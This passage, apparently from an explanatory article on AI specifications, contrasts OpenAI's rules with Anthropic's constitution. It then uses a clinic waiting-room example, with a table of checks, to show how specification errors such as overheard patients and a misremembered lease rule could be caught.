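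Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Outsiders can test rules more easily, for example by counting how often a model asks before paying a changed bank account. A model with good character might do better in a case the rules don't cover, but it is harder to say in advance what counts as a failure.

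### Two errors in the waiting room

Suppose the clinic's specification contains two mistakes. First, it requires only that nobody seated can make out what a patient says at the desk. The new room has 18 seats, but 21 people are waiting at ten on a Monday, so three stand beside the desk and hear everything. Second, it rules out drilling only in the outer wall, because that is how the manager remembers the landlord's rule, but the lease forbids drilling in every wall.

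| Check | Standing patients overhear | Drilling rule is wrong | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Probably missed | Missed | Related experiments with people |
| Particular cases | Caught, if the system tries a crowded Monday | Missed | 15 developers |
| Tracing | Missed | Missed | Recorded agent runs |
| Asking again | Missed | Missed | Related experiments with people |
| Second proposal | Caught, if it covers everyone waiting | Missed, unless it asks for the lease | Proposal |
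| Reversible steps | Caught by a trial on a Monday | Avoided if the panels stand on the floor | Proposal |

A crowded Monday is an obvious case to try, because rooms that satisfy the specification could differ in where patients stand. The manager says at once that three people listening at the desk is unacceptable, and the line changes from "nobody seated" to "nobody waiting." The case also reopens an earlier choice, because the manager gave up four seats to gain privacy, and without them people end up standing beside the desk. With 22 seats, all 21 patients could sit down, although half the seats in that layout are within earshot.

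The drilling rule passes these checks because they mostly compare the specification with the manager's own words and judgment. The manager approves the rule, repeats it a week later and sees nothing wrong with a picture of panels on an inner wall. ProvenanceGuard would trace the rule to a clear statement by the manager. Asking the manager more questions won't help, but the system can mark the rule as a claim about the lease and ask for a copy of the lease before any drilling starts.
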